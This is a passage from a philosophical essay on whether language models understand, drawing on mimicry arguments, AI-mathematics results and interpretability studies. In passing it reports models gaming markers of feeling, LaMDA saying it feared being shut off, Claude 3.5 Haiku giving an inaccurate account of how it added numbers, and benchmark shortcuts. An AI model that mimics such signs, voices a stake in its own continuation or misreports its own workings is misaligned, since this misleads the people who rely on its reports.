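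Fagan (2026), in *Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety*, suggests one difference that a visitor to Leibniz's mill could look for. He compares a complete table of replies, like the one Maudlin imagined, with a machine that works out the same replies from a small set of reusable parts and rules. Fagan divides the amount of successful output a machine produces by the amount of information it must store to produce it.

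Suppose each machine answers 100 sums. A table with an answer for every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries, so it would score 100 divided by 1,000,000, or one ten-thousandth, if all the answers were equally long. For numbers up to 999,999, the table needs a trillion entries, and its score falls to one ten-billionth. The machine that carries digits can use the same rules for both ranges, so its score hardly changes.

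This difference inside the mill is real even if the mill contains only parts pushing one another. But Fagan's name for his ratio, "operational consciousness", is misleading. A pocket calculator also works from compact rules, and by his formula the table's score would double if people asked it twice as many questions, though nothing inside it had changed. The ratio measures how economical a machine is. Economy may be a sign of understanding, since people who understand arithmetic don't have to memorise every sum, but understanding must involve more than that.

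### Real magic

Feser compared computers with stage magicians to argue that computers only imitate intelligence. Dennett used stage magic to argue for nearly the opposite view. He liked to quote Lee Siegel, who wrote a book about magic in India. When Siegel told people about the book, they asked whether it was about real magic, meaning miracles and supernatural powers. He said no, it was about conjuring tricks. Siegel observed that people reserve the term "real magic" for magic that doesn't exist and don't apply it to the magic that people can actually do.

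Dennett thought that people treat consciousness in the same way. When someone explains it as a collection of ordinary processes, they assume he must have left out the real thing. If we apply his view to understanding, a person who grasps a proof is also performing a collection of tricks. She recognises patterns, remembers earlier steps and checks one line against another, and no single part of her brain understands the proof. On this view, using tricks doesn't distinguish a machine from us.

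Dennett also told the story of Ralph Hull, an American card magician with a trick called "The Tuned Deck". Hull claimed to find a card by listening to the vibrations of the pack. Other magicians watched him do it many times and never worked out how. When they tested a hypothesis, he repeated the trick in a way that ruled it out. He was switching between several methods that they already knew. The most deceptive part was the word "The" in the name, which made them look for a single secret. Dennett suspected that philosophers make this mistake about consciousness, and it would be just as easy to make about understanding. Someone who has heard how people remember, infer and correct themselves may still ask how they *understand*, as if that were one more thing to explain.

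An obvious objection is that Dennett has explained understanding away. Explaining something is different from showing that it never existed. Scientists explained lightning as an electrical discharge without denying that it was real, whereas finding other causes for the misfortunes blamed on witches led them to conclude that there were no witches. Dennett's critics think his account eliminates the mind in the same way but keeps the word. Searle would say that the tricks leave out the one thing he had asked about, his knowledge of what "hamburger" means.

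Which comparison is better depends on how much of what we believed about understanding would survive the explanation, and much of it would. The woman could still explain the proof to a friend, notice a missing step and use the same method on another problem. We might have to give up the belief that she did all this through a single inner act of grasping, but that belief was never the main reason we wanted to know whether someone understood. This won't satisfy a reader who is sure he finds such an act in himself whenever he reads a sentence. Dennett has to persuade him that he is mistaken about his own mind, which Siegel's joke can't do.

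Dennett's comparison undermines a quick argument against machine understanding, but it doesn't show that any machine understands. Even if human understanding consists entirely of tricks, a language model might lack some of the important ones, as ELIZA plainly did.

### Do people who know more see less magic?

There is some evidence that people who know more about AI find it less magical, as Weizenbaum would have expected. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies of how knowledge of AI relates to willingness to use it.

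In one of these studies, 1,006 people, recruited to match the US population, took a 25-question test about AI. Half of them got 13 or fewer right. They then rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and said whether they would prefer a human or an AI to do five tasks, such as creating a recipe or coming up with a funny story. For each extra correct answer, people's average rating of AI as magical was 0.09 points lower, and their preference for AI over humans was 0.10 points lower.

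Tully and colleagues conclude that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it because it seems magical to them. But they estimate that the perception of magic accounted for only 0.01 to 0.03 of those 0.10 points, so most of the link in that study must have another explanation.

A second study gave 1,000 people a 17-question test. Those who scored lower were again more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe at it, but they also thought it was less capable and were more afraid of it. In another study, with 1,006 participants, the link between knowledge and willingness to use AI depended on the task. People who knew less were keener to use AI for tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, while people who knew more were keener to use it for tasks like checking facts.

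None of these studies shows that learning about AI *makes* it seem less magical. Tully and colleagues measured what people already knew rather than teaching them about AI, partly because it is hard to change someone's knowledge of AI quickly. People who know more about AI may also differ in other ways. In one study, those who did well on the AI test also tended to do well on questions about history, biology, geography and literature. The ratings of magic also didn't measure whether people thought AI understands anything. However magical AI seems to someone, they could think it understands a great deal or nothing at all.

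Even if better studies found that people stop crediting AI with understanding once they learn how it works, this wouldn't tell us whether they were right before or after. Tully and colleagues assume that the right view is that of the better-informed people, who they say recognise that AI can predict how funny a joke is without having a sense of humour. That may be true, but they didn't test it. A medical student who had spent a year dissecting bodies would know much more about people than she did before, and might find them less wonderful, but she would still be wrong to conclude that her patients had no thoughts.

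Experts can also change their minds for good reasons, depending on what they have learned. ELIZA treats everything after "I am" in the same way, which would probably not be true of a program that understood its user. But a language model would work by multiplying numbers whether or not it understood anything, so learning only that fact gives an expert no reason to change her mind, unless she already has a reason to think that no amount of multiplication could produce understanding.

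## If a machine was made to seem to understand, does its behaviour show that it does?

Even if knowing how a machine was made can't prove that it lacks understanding, that knowledge might be a good reason to distrust the machine's signs of understanding, as in Tim Maudlin's example of the imitation fruit.

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) develop this thought into a detailed argument in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. They write about consciousness, but much of what they say is about evidence in general.

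### Monarchs and viceroys

Monarch butterflies are toxic, so predators avoid them. Viceroy butterflies have evolved wings that look much the same, so predators avoid them too. Schwitzgebel and Pober define mimicry by the three roles in this example. The monarch is the model, and its wings reliably signal its poison. The predators are the audience, because they treat such wings as a sign of poison. The viceroy is the mimic, because it has such wings only because of how the audience reacts to the model's.

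The same wing pattern is therefore good evidence that a monarch is toxic but poor evidence that a viceroy is, because the predators' reaction would have favoured the viceroy's pattern whether or not it was toxic. A bird would have to taste a viceroy to find out. Schwitzgebel and Pober mention that the real case is more complicated than the textbook version, and that viceroys may be toxic to some predators. Viceroys would still count as mimics, as long as the monarch's wings explain theirs.

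A cloud can look like a dog without mimicking one, because nobody's reaction to dogs explains its shape. A mimic doesn't have to fool anyone. A toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on mimics a greeting, even though she knows it isn't greeting her. It makes that sound because its designers expected her to recognise a greeting, not because it intends to greet anybody.

Schwitzgebel and Pober think that language models are far more complicated mimics. A woman who writes that Sacramento is the capital of California almost certainly knows that it is. ChatGPT writes the same sentence because engineers trained it to match human text so that readers would find its output meaningful. The first stage of training scores the model only on how well it matches the text, so if people had written something else, the model would too, even if the world were the same.

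That last point is weaker than it looks. A schoolboy in Norway who learned the capital of California from a textbook would also say "Fresno" if the textbook did, yet we say he knows the answer because the book is right. Schwitzgebel and Pober could reply that the boy understood what cities and capitals are before he opened the book, while we are still trying to find out whether the model understands this.

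They conclude only that we can't infer from a mimic's copied behaviour that it is conscious, which leaves open that it might be. Someone who thinks a language model is conscious needs either separate evidence or an argument that nothing could produce the behaviour without consciousness.

### Why aliens would get the benefit of the doubt

Suppose creatures from another star arrive in spacecraft, pursue complicated goals, and communicate and cooperate with one another. Schwitzgebel and Pober would assume the creatures were conscious before anyone had examined their bodies. They appeal to the Copernican principle from cosmology, that we should not expect to occupy a special place in the universe without evidence that we do.

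Schwitzgebel and Pober assume that behaviour as sophisticated as ours evolves independently at least a thousand times in the observable universe, or about once per billion galaxies. If humans were the only conscious species among all these, we would be inexplicably lucky. If a tenth of them were conscious, our being among that tenth would take less luck. But then there should be some striking difference between the conscious species and the rest, and until we find one, Schwitzgebel and Pober would presume that every such species is conscious.

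A history of mimicry is a difference of this kind. Schwitzgebel and Pober think that if a social robot was built to copy human behaviour, we should hold back from calling it conscious, even if it behaves in as sophisticated a way as the aliens do. They accept that if an alien and a robot were alike in everything that matters for consciousness, either both would be conscious or neither would, but they are asking what we should believe while we don't know what matters. They apply the same standard to organisms and machines. An alien organism that had evolved to mimic conscious beings would lose the benefit of the doubt, while a robotic probe that aliens had built to explore and repair itself would keep it. In *Against Organic/Artificial Parity in Consciousness Attributions*, the slides for an earlier talk, they add that mimics may be easier to build, which is a reason to expect them among our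 own machines. A programmer could get a long way with rules such as smiling whenever the user seems pleased.

It seems better to apply the argument to particular pieces of behaviour than to whole creatures. Suppose the aliens had learned English from our television broadcasts, and one of them said, "I'm so thrilled to be here." That would be poor evidence that it was thrilled, since it might have picked up the phrase from chat shows, but their spacecraft would still be good evidence that they had minds.

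### From feeling to understanding

The mimicry argument applies to understanding almost unchanged. In Schwitzgebel and Pober's Sacramento example, the hidden feature is knowledge rather than feeling. If understanding is a grasp of meaning, people's sensible answers are a sign that they grasp what they are saying, but a machine trained to produce such answers might give them whether or not it grasps anything.

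The mimicry argument applies less well if understanding is a reliable ability, because mimicry requires a gap between a sign and what it indicates. Schwitzgebel and Pober say that copying someone who holds up three fingers is mimicry only if the fingers mean something further, such as membership of a club. A machine that can get any sum right has the ability to add, rather than just showing a sign of it. Any test covers only some sums, but a longer and less predictable test is harder to pass without the ability.

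If understanding is a reliable ability, we hardly need Copernican reasoning to decide that aliens understand things, because building spacecraft already shows such an ability. The reasoning does apply to understanding as a grasp of meaning, since it would be remarkable luck if we were the only beings in the universe whose words meant anything to them.

### The gaming problem

Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch, philosophers who study animal minds, described a related difficulty in *What has feelings?*, an essay for the magazine Aeon that also appears in YFile (2023). To find out whether an animal feels pain, scientists look for markers, such as nursing a wound or avoiding a place where it was hurt. Engineers at Imperial College London have built a robotic patient that grimaces when a trainee doctor presses too hard. A grimace is a good marker of pain in a person, but the robot only has to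 register the pressure and produce a matching face.

Andrews and Birch call this "gaming", and they think language models do it on a huge scale without any intention to deceive. In 2022 the engineer Blake Lemoine leaked conversations in which LaMDA, a Google language model, said it was deeply afraid of being turned off. Its training text was full of people describing their fears, and it also contained information about which descriptions other people believe. Andrews and Birch noted that their own essay would soon be training text too. If a model later produced the desperate plea they had invented as an example, its training on the essay could explain why. Octopuses don't raise this worry, because they can't learn about the markers from human writing and nobody designed them to pass tests for them.

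Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, similarly warns that mimicry is an unusually severe problem when a system has learned its behaviour from the kind of beings whose minds are in question. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), Birch expects millions of users to credit AI companions with human-like consciousness because of mimicry and role-play. But he also takes seriously the possibility that AI is conscious in a way profoundly unlike ours, in which case we could learn little from its human manner about what its experience is like.

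Tests of understanding have the same problem. Teachers listen for pupils who can put an idea in their own words, give a fresh example or explain where a common mistake comes from, and many web pages explain how to do all three. A model that offers "another way to see this" gives one of the signs teachers listen for. Such remarks are easier to fake than a correct answer to a question nobody has asked before.

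Andrews and Birch say that a marker loses its value as evidence once a system can game it. It might be more accurate to say that the marker loses value to the extent that gaming makes it likely to appear.

### How much should fluent talk count?

A calculation with invented numbers shows the difference this makes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 machines understand what people say to them, so a machine picked at random has a 20% chance of understanding before we hear it talk. Of those 200, 180 (90%) talk fluently. What we should conclude from fluent talk depends on how many of the other 800 also talk fluently.

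| Chance of the sign without understanding | Machines that show it and understand | Machines that show it and don't | Chance that a machine showing it understands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 180 | 8 | 180 ÷ 188, or about 96% |
| 10% | 180 | 80 | 180 ÷ 260, or about 69% |
| 80% | 180 | 640 | 180 ÷ 820, or about 22% |

The top row roughly describes the situation before language models, when almost nothing that lacked understanding could keep up a conversation. The bottom row describes the situation if training on human text makes fluency likely with or without understanding. The machine talks equally well in both cases, but its fluency raises the probability that it understands from 20% to 96% in the first case and only to 22% in the second. A sign that imitation produced only one time in ten would be much more useful than fluency in the second case, though not conclusive.

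The 22% is still slightly more than the 20% we started with. Learning that a machine is a mimic leaves us with less evidence that it understands, but isn't evidence against it. This is the main difference between the mimicry argument and Feser's. He in effect starts at 0%, because he thinks computing could never produce understanding, so nothing the machine does could raise his estimate. A less committed sceptic who starts at 1% would move to about 8% after seeing the sign in the middle row. Two people can therefore agree about how strong the evidence is and still disagree about whether the machine understands.

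The strength of several signs taken together also depends on whether they are independent. Two signs from the middle row would raise a probability of 20% to about 95%, but only if, among machines without understanding, those that show one sign are no more likely to show the other. If a single trick produces both, the second adds almost nothing. For the same reason, a thousand fluent conversations with the same model are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent signs would be.

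### Children learn by imitation too

Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that copying people can make a machine's words untrustworthy without making a toddler's untrustworthy too, because children imitate but are mostly not mimics. If a father points to an unfamiliar object and says "blicket", and his daughter repeats it, she says the word because she has grasped that it refers to the object. When she shouts "no!" at bedtime, she does so because she is reluctant, not to reproduce the outward signs of reluctance for an audience. Children do mimic when they pretend, for example by grabbing a toy briefcase and announcing that they will be late for work.

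This is a sensible description of children, but it depends on the assumption that the girl understands, and a critic likewise starts from an assumption about whether the model does. We have other evidence that the girl understands. She will look for the blicket if it rolls under the sofa, and she wanted things and complained before she had any words to copy. She also has the same kind of brain as the adults she is copying. We have no similar evidence for a model that has learned only from text. So the comparison shows that imitation is compatible with understanding, and that we don't normally judge whether a child understands from her copied words alone.

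### What it takes to predict a story

The mimicry argument would also be weaker if the best way to imitate writers was to understand what they wrote about. Suppose a network has to continue this story: "The hamburger cost $7.40. He paid with a ten-dollar bill, and the waiter brought him back". The next words are probably "$2.60". A network could memorise a few such cases, but there are far too many combinations of prices and banknotes to memorise them all. A network that had learned to subtract would predict the text better, and training rewards better prediction.

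Schwitzgebel and Pober allow that a mimic might acquire the thing it mimics. The easiest way for a butterfly to grow a monarch's pattern might have been to make a chemical that happened to be toxic, which would have made the mimics poisonous too. Likewise, they say, language models might sometimes succeed at mimicry by acquiring inner states that resemble ours. Elsewhere they argue that over evolutionary time, the obvious way for a creature to behave reliably as if it had a long-term memory is to have one. How close a mimic must come to the real thing depends on how demanding its audience is. Only a godlike audience could force it to acquire the real thing, and people are often satisfied with much less.

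The training objective is harder to satisfy than a human reader in one respect, because it penalises every bad prediction, including those a reader wouldn't notice. The restaurant story gives some reason to think that a good predictor can subtract. It gives less reason to think that the predictor knows what money is, since a network that had learned only how price-like symbols go together would also produce "$2.60". Researchers can look inside a network to check which of the two it has learned.

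### When engineers reward success

Engineers want the programs a model writes to run and its answers to be right, not just to look right, which is one reason to doubt Feser's claim that computers are designed only to imitate. Schwitzgebel and Pober agree that further training can reward a model for being correct or for achieving a goal, and that such a model is no longer purely a mimic. They think imitation still explains most of what today's models do, including why we can read their output, but that the mimicry argument would not apply to a model trained mainly by engaging with the world.

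We don't have to wait for such a model if we judge each piece of behaviour separately. When a program outputs "I've thought hard about this, and I'm delighted to say it works!", the delight is probably mimicry. But we can test whether the code works by running it, and the result doesn't depend on how closely the code resembles code that people wrote.

The clearest recent examples come from mathematics. When the institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. By September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems. No one could come close to that score by repeating familiar phrases. But the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers. And because a program checks only the final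 answer, a model can sometimes reach it by a shortcut that would not count as a proof.

Open problems are a harder test. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of them. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 that were still open in August 2026, which Bloom had picked for their interest and difficulty. The systems worked without human help on a budget of $300 per problem. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none. Its failures are only weak evidence that it doesn't understand mathematics, because no mathematician had solved those problems either.

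Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus did slightly less selective work. It solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, including two that had been open for 56 years, the Russian site iXBT reported in *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026).

A much more famous result followed in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after several independent programs had checked its 17 million lines of code. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao had said he was fairly sure that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection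 between distant areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

### Does a new proof show understanding?

The case that behaviour does show understanding is that a proof's correctness isn't a surface feature. Predators avoid the viceroy butterfly because it looks right, but Lean's checker tests a proof's logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the checker applies basic logical axioms and looks for gaps. A proof that only looked right would therefore fail, however elegantly it was written. Mimicry may explain why Claude writes in the symbols mathematicians use, but it doesn't explain why 17 million lines of them are correct.

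Before we treat such a result as one that imitation would rarely produce, we should ask what else could have produced it. Adamczewski and Bloom list several worries that Tao raised about AI's successes in mathematics. Companies announce the problems their systems solve but not their failures. Outsiders often don't know how much a mathematician guided the work, or how much of the solution was already in print. Adamczewski and Bloom could deal with most of these by fixing the list of problems in advance and leaving the systems to work alone, but they couldn't rule out that parts of a solution were in the training text.

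Guidance matters for the Riemann hypothesis too. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge said he steered the project towards a promising approach, after which Claude made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Lean can certify that the proof is correct, but it can't show who came up with the ideas. If Alpöge's account is accurate, though, his understanding can't explain the parts he couldn't follow.

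A sceptic can accept all this and say that it shows ability without any grasp of meaning. AlphaProof Nexus repeatedly proposes a proof, checks it with Lean and tries again. Natural selection also works by trial and error, and it produced the eye without understanding optics. But blind trial and error wouldn't get far in mathematics. If a proof had 50 steps with ten plausible moves at each, there would be 10⁵⁰ sequences to try, so something has to pick out the promising ones. When DeepMind's researchers replaced their elaborate system with a simpler one that just alternated between a language model and Lean, it also solved all nine Erdős problems, although the hardest cost more. Much of the skill therefore seems to be in the language model, and telling a promising idea from a hopeless one is a large part of what mathematicians mean by understanding their subject.

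How much the proof should change our minds depends on how much more likely it is with understanding than without. It can be unlikely even for a machine that understands, since nearly everyone who understands mathematics would fail to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If the chances were 0.9% with understanding and 0.1% without, to invent numbers again, a 20% probability of understanding would still rise to about 69%. Someone who thinks that a guided search without understanding had almost as good a chance of success would barely change their estimate.

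The evidence is also narrow. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that a system could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. If understanding is a reliable ability, this is not puzzling, since a person can understand number theory and be bad at planning weddings. We would just have to specify what the machine understands, rather than say that it understands in general.

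If understanding means grasping meaning, it is hard to test for in mathematics, because people can do more there by form alone than anywhere else. Lean's checker can check a proof about primes, though hardly anyone would say it knows what a prime number is. But it is also harder to say what Claude would be missing in mathematics. A system that has only read about hamburgers has never seen or tasted one, whereas nobody has ever seen or tasted a prime number. A number theorist's grasp of primes seems to consist largely in what she can do with them, such as finding them, proving theorems about them and noticing when a claim can't be right.

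## How much do the makers of language models know about what happens inside them?

Feser says that we can ignore how well a computer performs because we know its methods, and Vannacci says that a known mechanism already explains what language models do. Both assume that somebody knows how these machines work, but the people who build them often deny that anyone does. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that outsiders are surprised and alarmed to learn that developers don't understand their own creations.

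### What engineers decide and what they have to discover

The makers of a language model know a great deal about it because they decided it. They chose the architecture, the training objective and the text. They also know the rule by which training changes each weight, which in its simplest form is:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The slope measures how quickly the penalty for bad predictions rises as the weight increases. If a weight is 0.30, the slope is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.28. An engineer could check this calculation for any weight at any point in training without knowing what that weight does in the finished model.

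After training, the makers have all of a model's weights, so they can read any number in it and repeat any step of its computation. But they don't have a description of the procedure those numbers implement. Biologists are in a similar position when they have read an organism's whole genome but don't know what many of its genes do.

Amodei contrasts language models with ordinary software. A delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it produced one word rather than another. He quotes his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions for training but don't decide every detail of the result, much as a gardener picks the species, the trellis and the amount of water but not where each leaf will grow.

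Amodei thinks this degree of ignorance is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. That seems exaggerated, since people baked bread for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. A more important reply is that a system can be complicated and still be of a known kind. Everyone knows the next snowflake will be ice, even though nobody can predict its exact shape. Feser could likewise say that a language model is a lot of calculation, whatever the details turn out to be.

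Amodei himself lists snowflakes among the systems that we understand in principle but not in detail, along with economies and the development of the human brain. The brain example weakens the reply, because biologists know in outline how a brain develops, from cells that divide, move and connect, but can't tell from this outline whether its owner will understand calculus. Some questions about a system depend only on what kind of thing it is, but others depend on the details. Whether a network has learned to subtract or has memorised a lot of sums depends on the details, and so does whether it does anything more than match patterns of words.

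### A network that learned Othello

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* argues against the common view that a language model is a vast tally of which words tend to follow which. On this view, the model continues "The best pet is a" with "dog" because "dog" often came next in its training text, and it has no grasp of what the words mean.

Li and colleagues tested a claim of this kind in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), using the board game Othello and a network small enough to study closely. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips any opposing discs that it traps in a line. The game can unfold in far too many ways for a network to memorise them all.

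The network was trained only on lists of moves, such as "A4", with one token for each of the 60 squares on which a player can move. Its training data didn't include the rules or a description of the board. It learned to predict which moves would be legal, and it was very rarely wrong. It didn't learn to win, because its training games consisted of random legal moves, as Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg explain in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023).

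To find out how, Li and colleagues trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to identify which disc was on each square from the first network's internal values. The probe did this far better than a similar probe on an untrained network. But a probe can find information that a network never uses, so they also changed the internal values until the probe's output showed that a particular disc had switched colour, and then looked at which moves the network predicted. The predictions changed to match the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced it. If the network had only tallied which moves tend to follow which, it would have had no representation of the board for them to change.

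The first team tried to read from the network whether each disc was black or white, and needed a fairly complicated probe to do it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that a much simpler probe worked if they looked instead for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, because the network kept track of the discs that way.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that all of them had learned the layout of the board. So the result doesn't depend on one unusual network. But Othello has simple, exact rules, and a network that can reconstruct a board from a list of moves might not be able to reconstruct a less orderly scene, such as a restaurant, from a story.

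### How Claude added 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic studied a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They looked for "features", patterns of internal activity that each respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 5. They traced how some features activate others as the model produces an answer, then suppressed or strengthened particular features to check that the answer depended on them.

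When researchers asked a language model to add 36 and 59, they found that it used two routes in parallel. One estimated the answer at somewhere near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 and 9 add up to 15. Combining the two results gave 95.

Nobody at Anthropic had designed this method. When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, but the model hadn't used it. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and had learned separately how to do it.

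This supports the mimicry argument, since the model's explanation closely imitates a person reporting what she has just done. It also means that the makers can't find out how a model works by asking it, though Anthropic points out that people can't report all the details of how their own brains work either. But the model really did add the numbers. It combined memorised facts about pairs of digits, which schoolchildren also use, with an estimate, and this method works for many sums.

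The same study found that the model planned rhymes. The researchers gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line. A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began that line, which it ended with "rabbit". When they suppressed the feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Although the model produces one token at a time, it was preparing for a word several tokens away. Training a language model to predict the next word therefore doesn't prevent it from looking further ahead.

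These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in another model, Claude 3 Sonnet, but he suspects that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

### Words that the model hasn't written

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of newer models, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It is relevant to understanding because it describes a method for finding concepts that a model is using but has not put into words. The title refers to a theory of consciousness, but the researchers take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

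Researchers worked out how a small change in a model's internal values at a given layer would affect its chance of producing each token in its vocabulary, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged these effects over a thousand varied texts to get a characteristic pattern for each token. They could then list the words whose patterns were strongest partway through a calculation, or replace one word's pattern with another's and let the calculation continue.

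One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answered "8". The pattern for "spider" was strong in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered "6".

Gurnee and colleagues compared the effect of replacing the animal with that of replacing the number, to check whether the pattern for "spider" contains some of the pattern for "8", in which case replacing it could insert a new answer directly. Replacing the animal had its effect at an earlier stage of the calculation, which suggests that the model identified the spider first and then used it to find the number of legs. They tried the same kind of replacement on 50 two-step questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that fitted the new concept 54% of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus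 4.5 each did so 70% of the time.

The researchers also asked several questions about one thing, such as the capital of France, its main language and its continent. The same replacement of "France" with "China" changed all three answers to the correct ones for China. This is hard to explain if the model has only learned to continue each sentence separately. But the method was less reliable over a wider range of subjects. It succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the change, and worked much better for countries than for number words.

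In another experiment, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish. When they asked it to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Gabriel García Márquez. After they replaced the model's internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", it named Victor Hugo. But when they made the same replacement and asked the model to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. The pattern that determined its answers about the language played no part in the model's ability to write Spanish.

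The researchers found something similar when they removed the strongest of these patterns regardless of topic. The model could still continue most ordinary text, but in the most severe version its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. It did better on mathematical problems when it could write out the steps, as people do when they have too much to keep in their heads. So sceptics seem to be right that fluent writing needs much less than it appears to. But the same model also has an internal stage where it works out which animal the question is about, so they would be wrong to conclude that nothing else is going on.

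The new method still explains only part of the model. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the patterns it picks out account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal activity. Anthropic was also studying its own models, though it invited outside comments. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion during which the report changed, partly in response to their questions. *J-Space*, an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, explains the method and reproduces a small example on an open model.

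### Defining a concept and failing to use it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) found models that can explain a concept well and then misapply it. They named this after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme makes alternate lines rhyme, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When they asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no.

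Mancoridis and colleagues first ask why exams work for people. An exam can include only a few of the possible questions about a concept, but a few are enough because people misunderstand things in a limited number of regular ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher can soon find the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a "keystone" if no person could answer all of them correctly without understanding the concept. But if a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, it may answer all the keystone questions correctly and still not understand.

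They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had given a correct definition, they asked it to use the concept in three ways:

| Task | Example | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | Is this pair of words a slant rhyme? | About 28%, where guessing would give 50% |
| Generating | Construct a game in which one player has a strictly dominant strategy | 40% |
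| Editing | Add what is missing so that this poem is a haiku | 40% |

(For classifying, Mancoridis and colleagues report a rate of 0.55, because they double the share of wrong answers so that guessing scores 1.)

They also had models produce an example of a concept and then judge, in a separate conversation, whether it was one. GPT-4o's judgement contradicted its example about a third of the time, compared with less than 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o in another test, where models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and marked the answers, so reasoning may not solve the problem. Some of these failures look more like slips than misunderstandings. Claude, for example, correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then failed to recognise its own answer as correct,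 a confusion that plenty of people who can define a third cousin would share.

That example points to a weakness in the study. Its argument depends on how people would do on the same tasks, but Mancoridis and colleagues did not give people the full set. They mostly rely on examples of mistakes that they think no person with the concept would make. Teachers often meet pupils who can recite a definition but not use it, so a correct definition may be poor evidence of understanding even in people. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this and tried counting a concept as understood only if the model had also classified several examples correctly, but this made later success only modestly more likely.

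The study is a good reason not to infer understanding from a model's ability to define a concept, since definitions are among the easiest things to copy from the web. Its results are a poor guide to how often the models of 2026 misapply concepts, because none of the models it tested, which included Llama-3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, was newer than early 2025. Someone would have to repeat the tests on current models to find out whether the rates still hold.

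### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, and could predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force. The force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Newton's law of gravitation applies not only to the orbits Kepler described as ellipses but also to other motion, such as an apple's fall. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that could predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

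Researchers trained a network with 109 million weights on the movements of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions became extremely accurate, even for solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it a little further on examples of the force acting on a planet. If the network had organised its knowledge of orbits around masses and distances, a few examples should have been enough for it to work out the rest, but its predictions of the forces were poor. The researchers searched for a formula that would describe these predictions and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. All five were nonsense, and in three of them the force didn't depend on distance. When they ran the same search on a comparison program that had direct access to the masses and positions, they got Newton's law every time.

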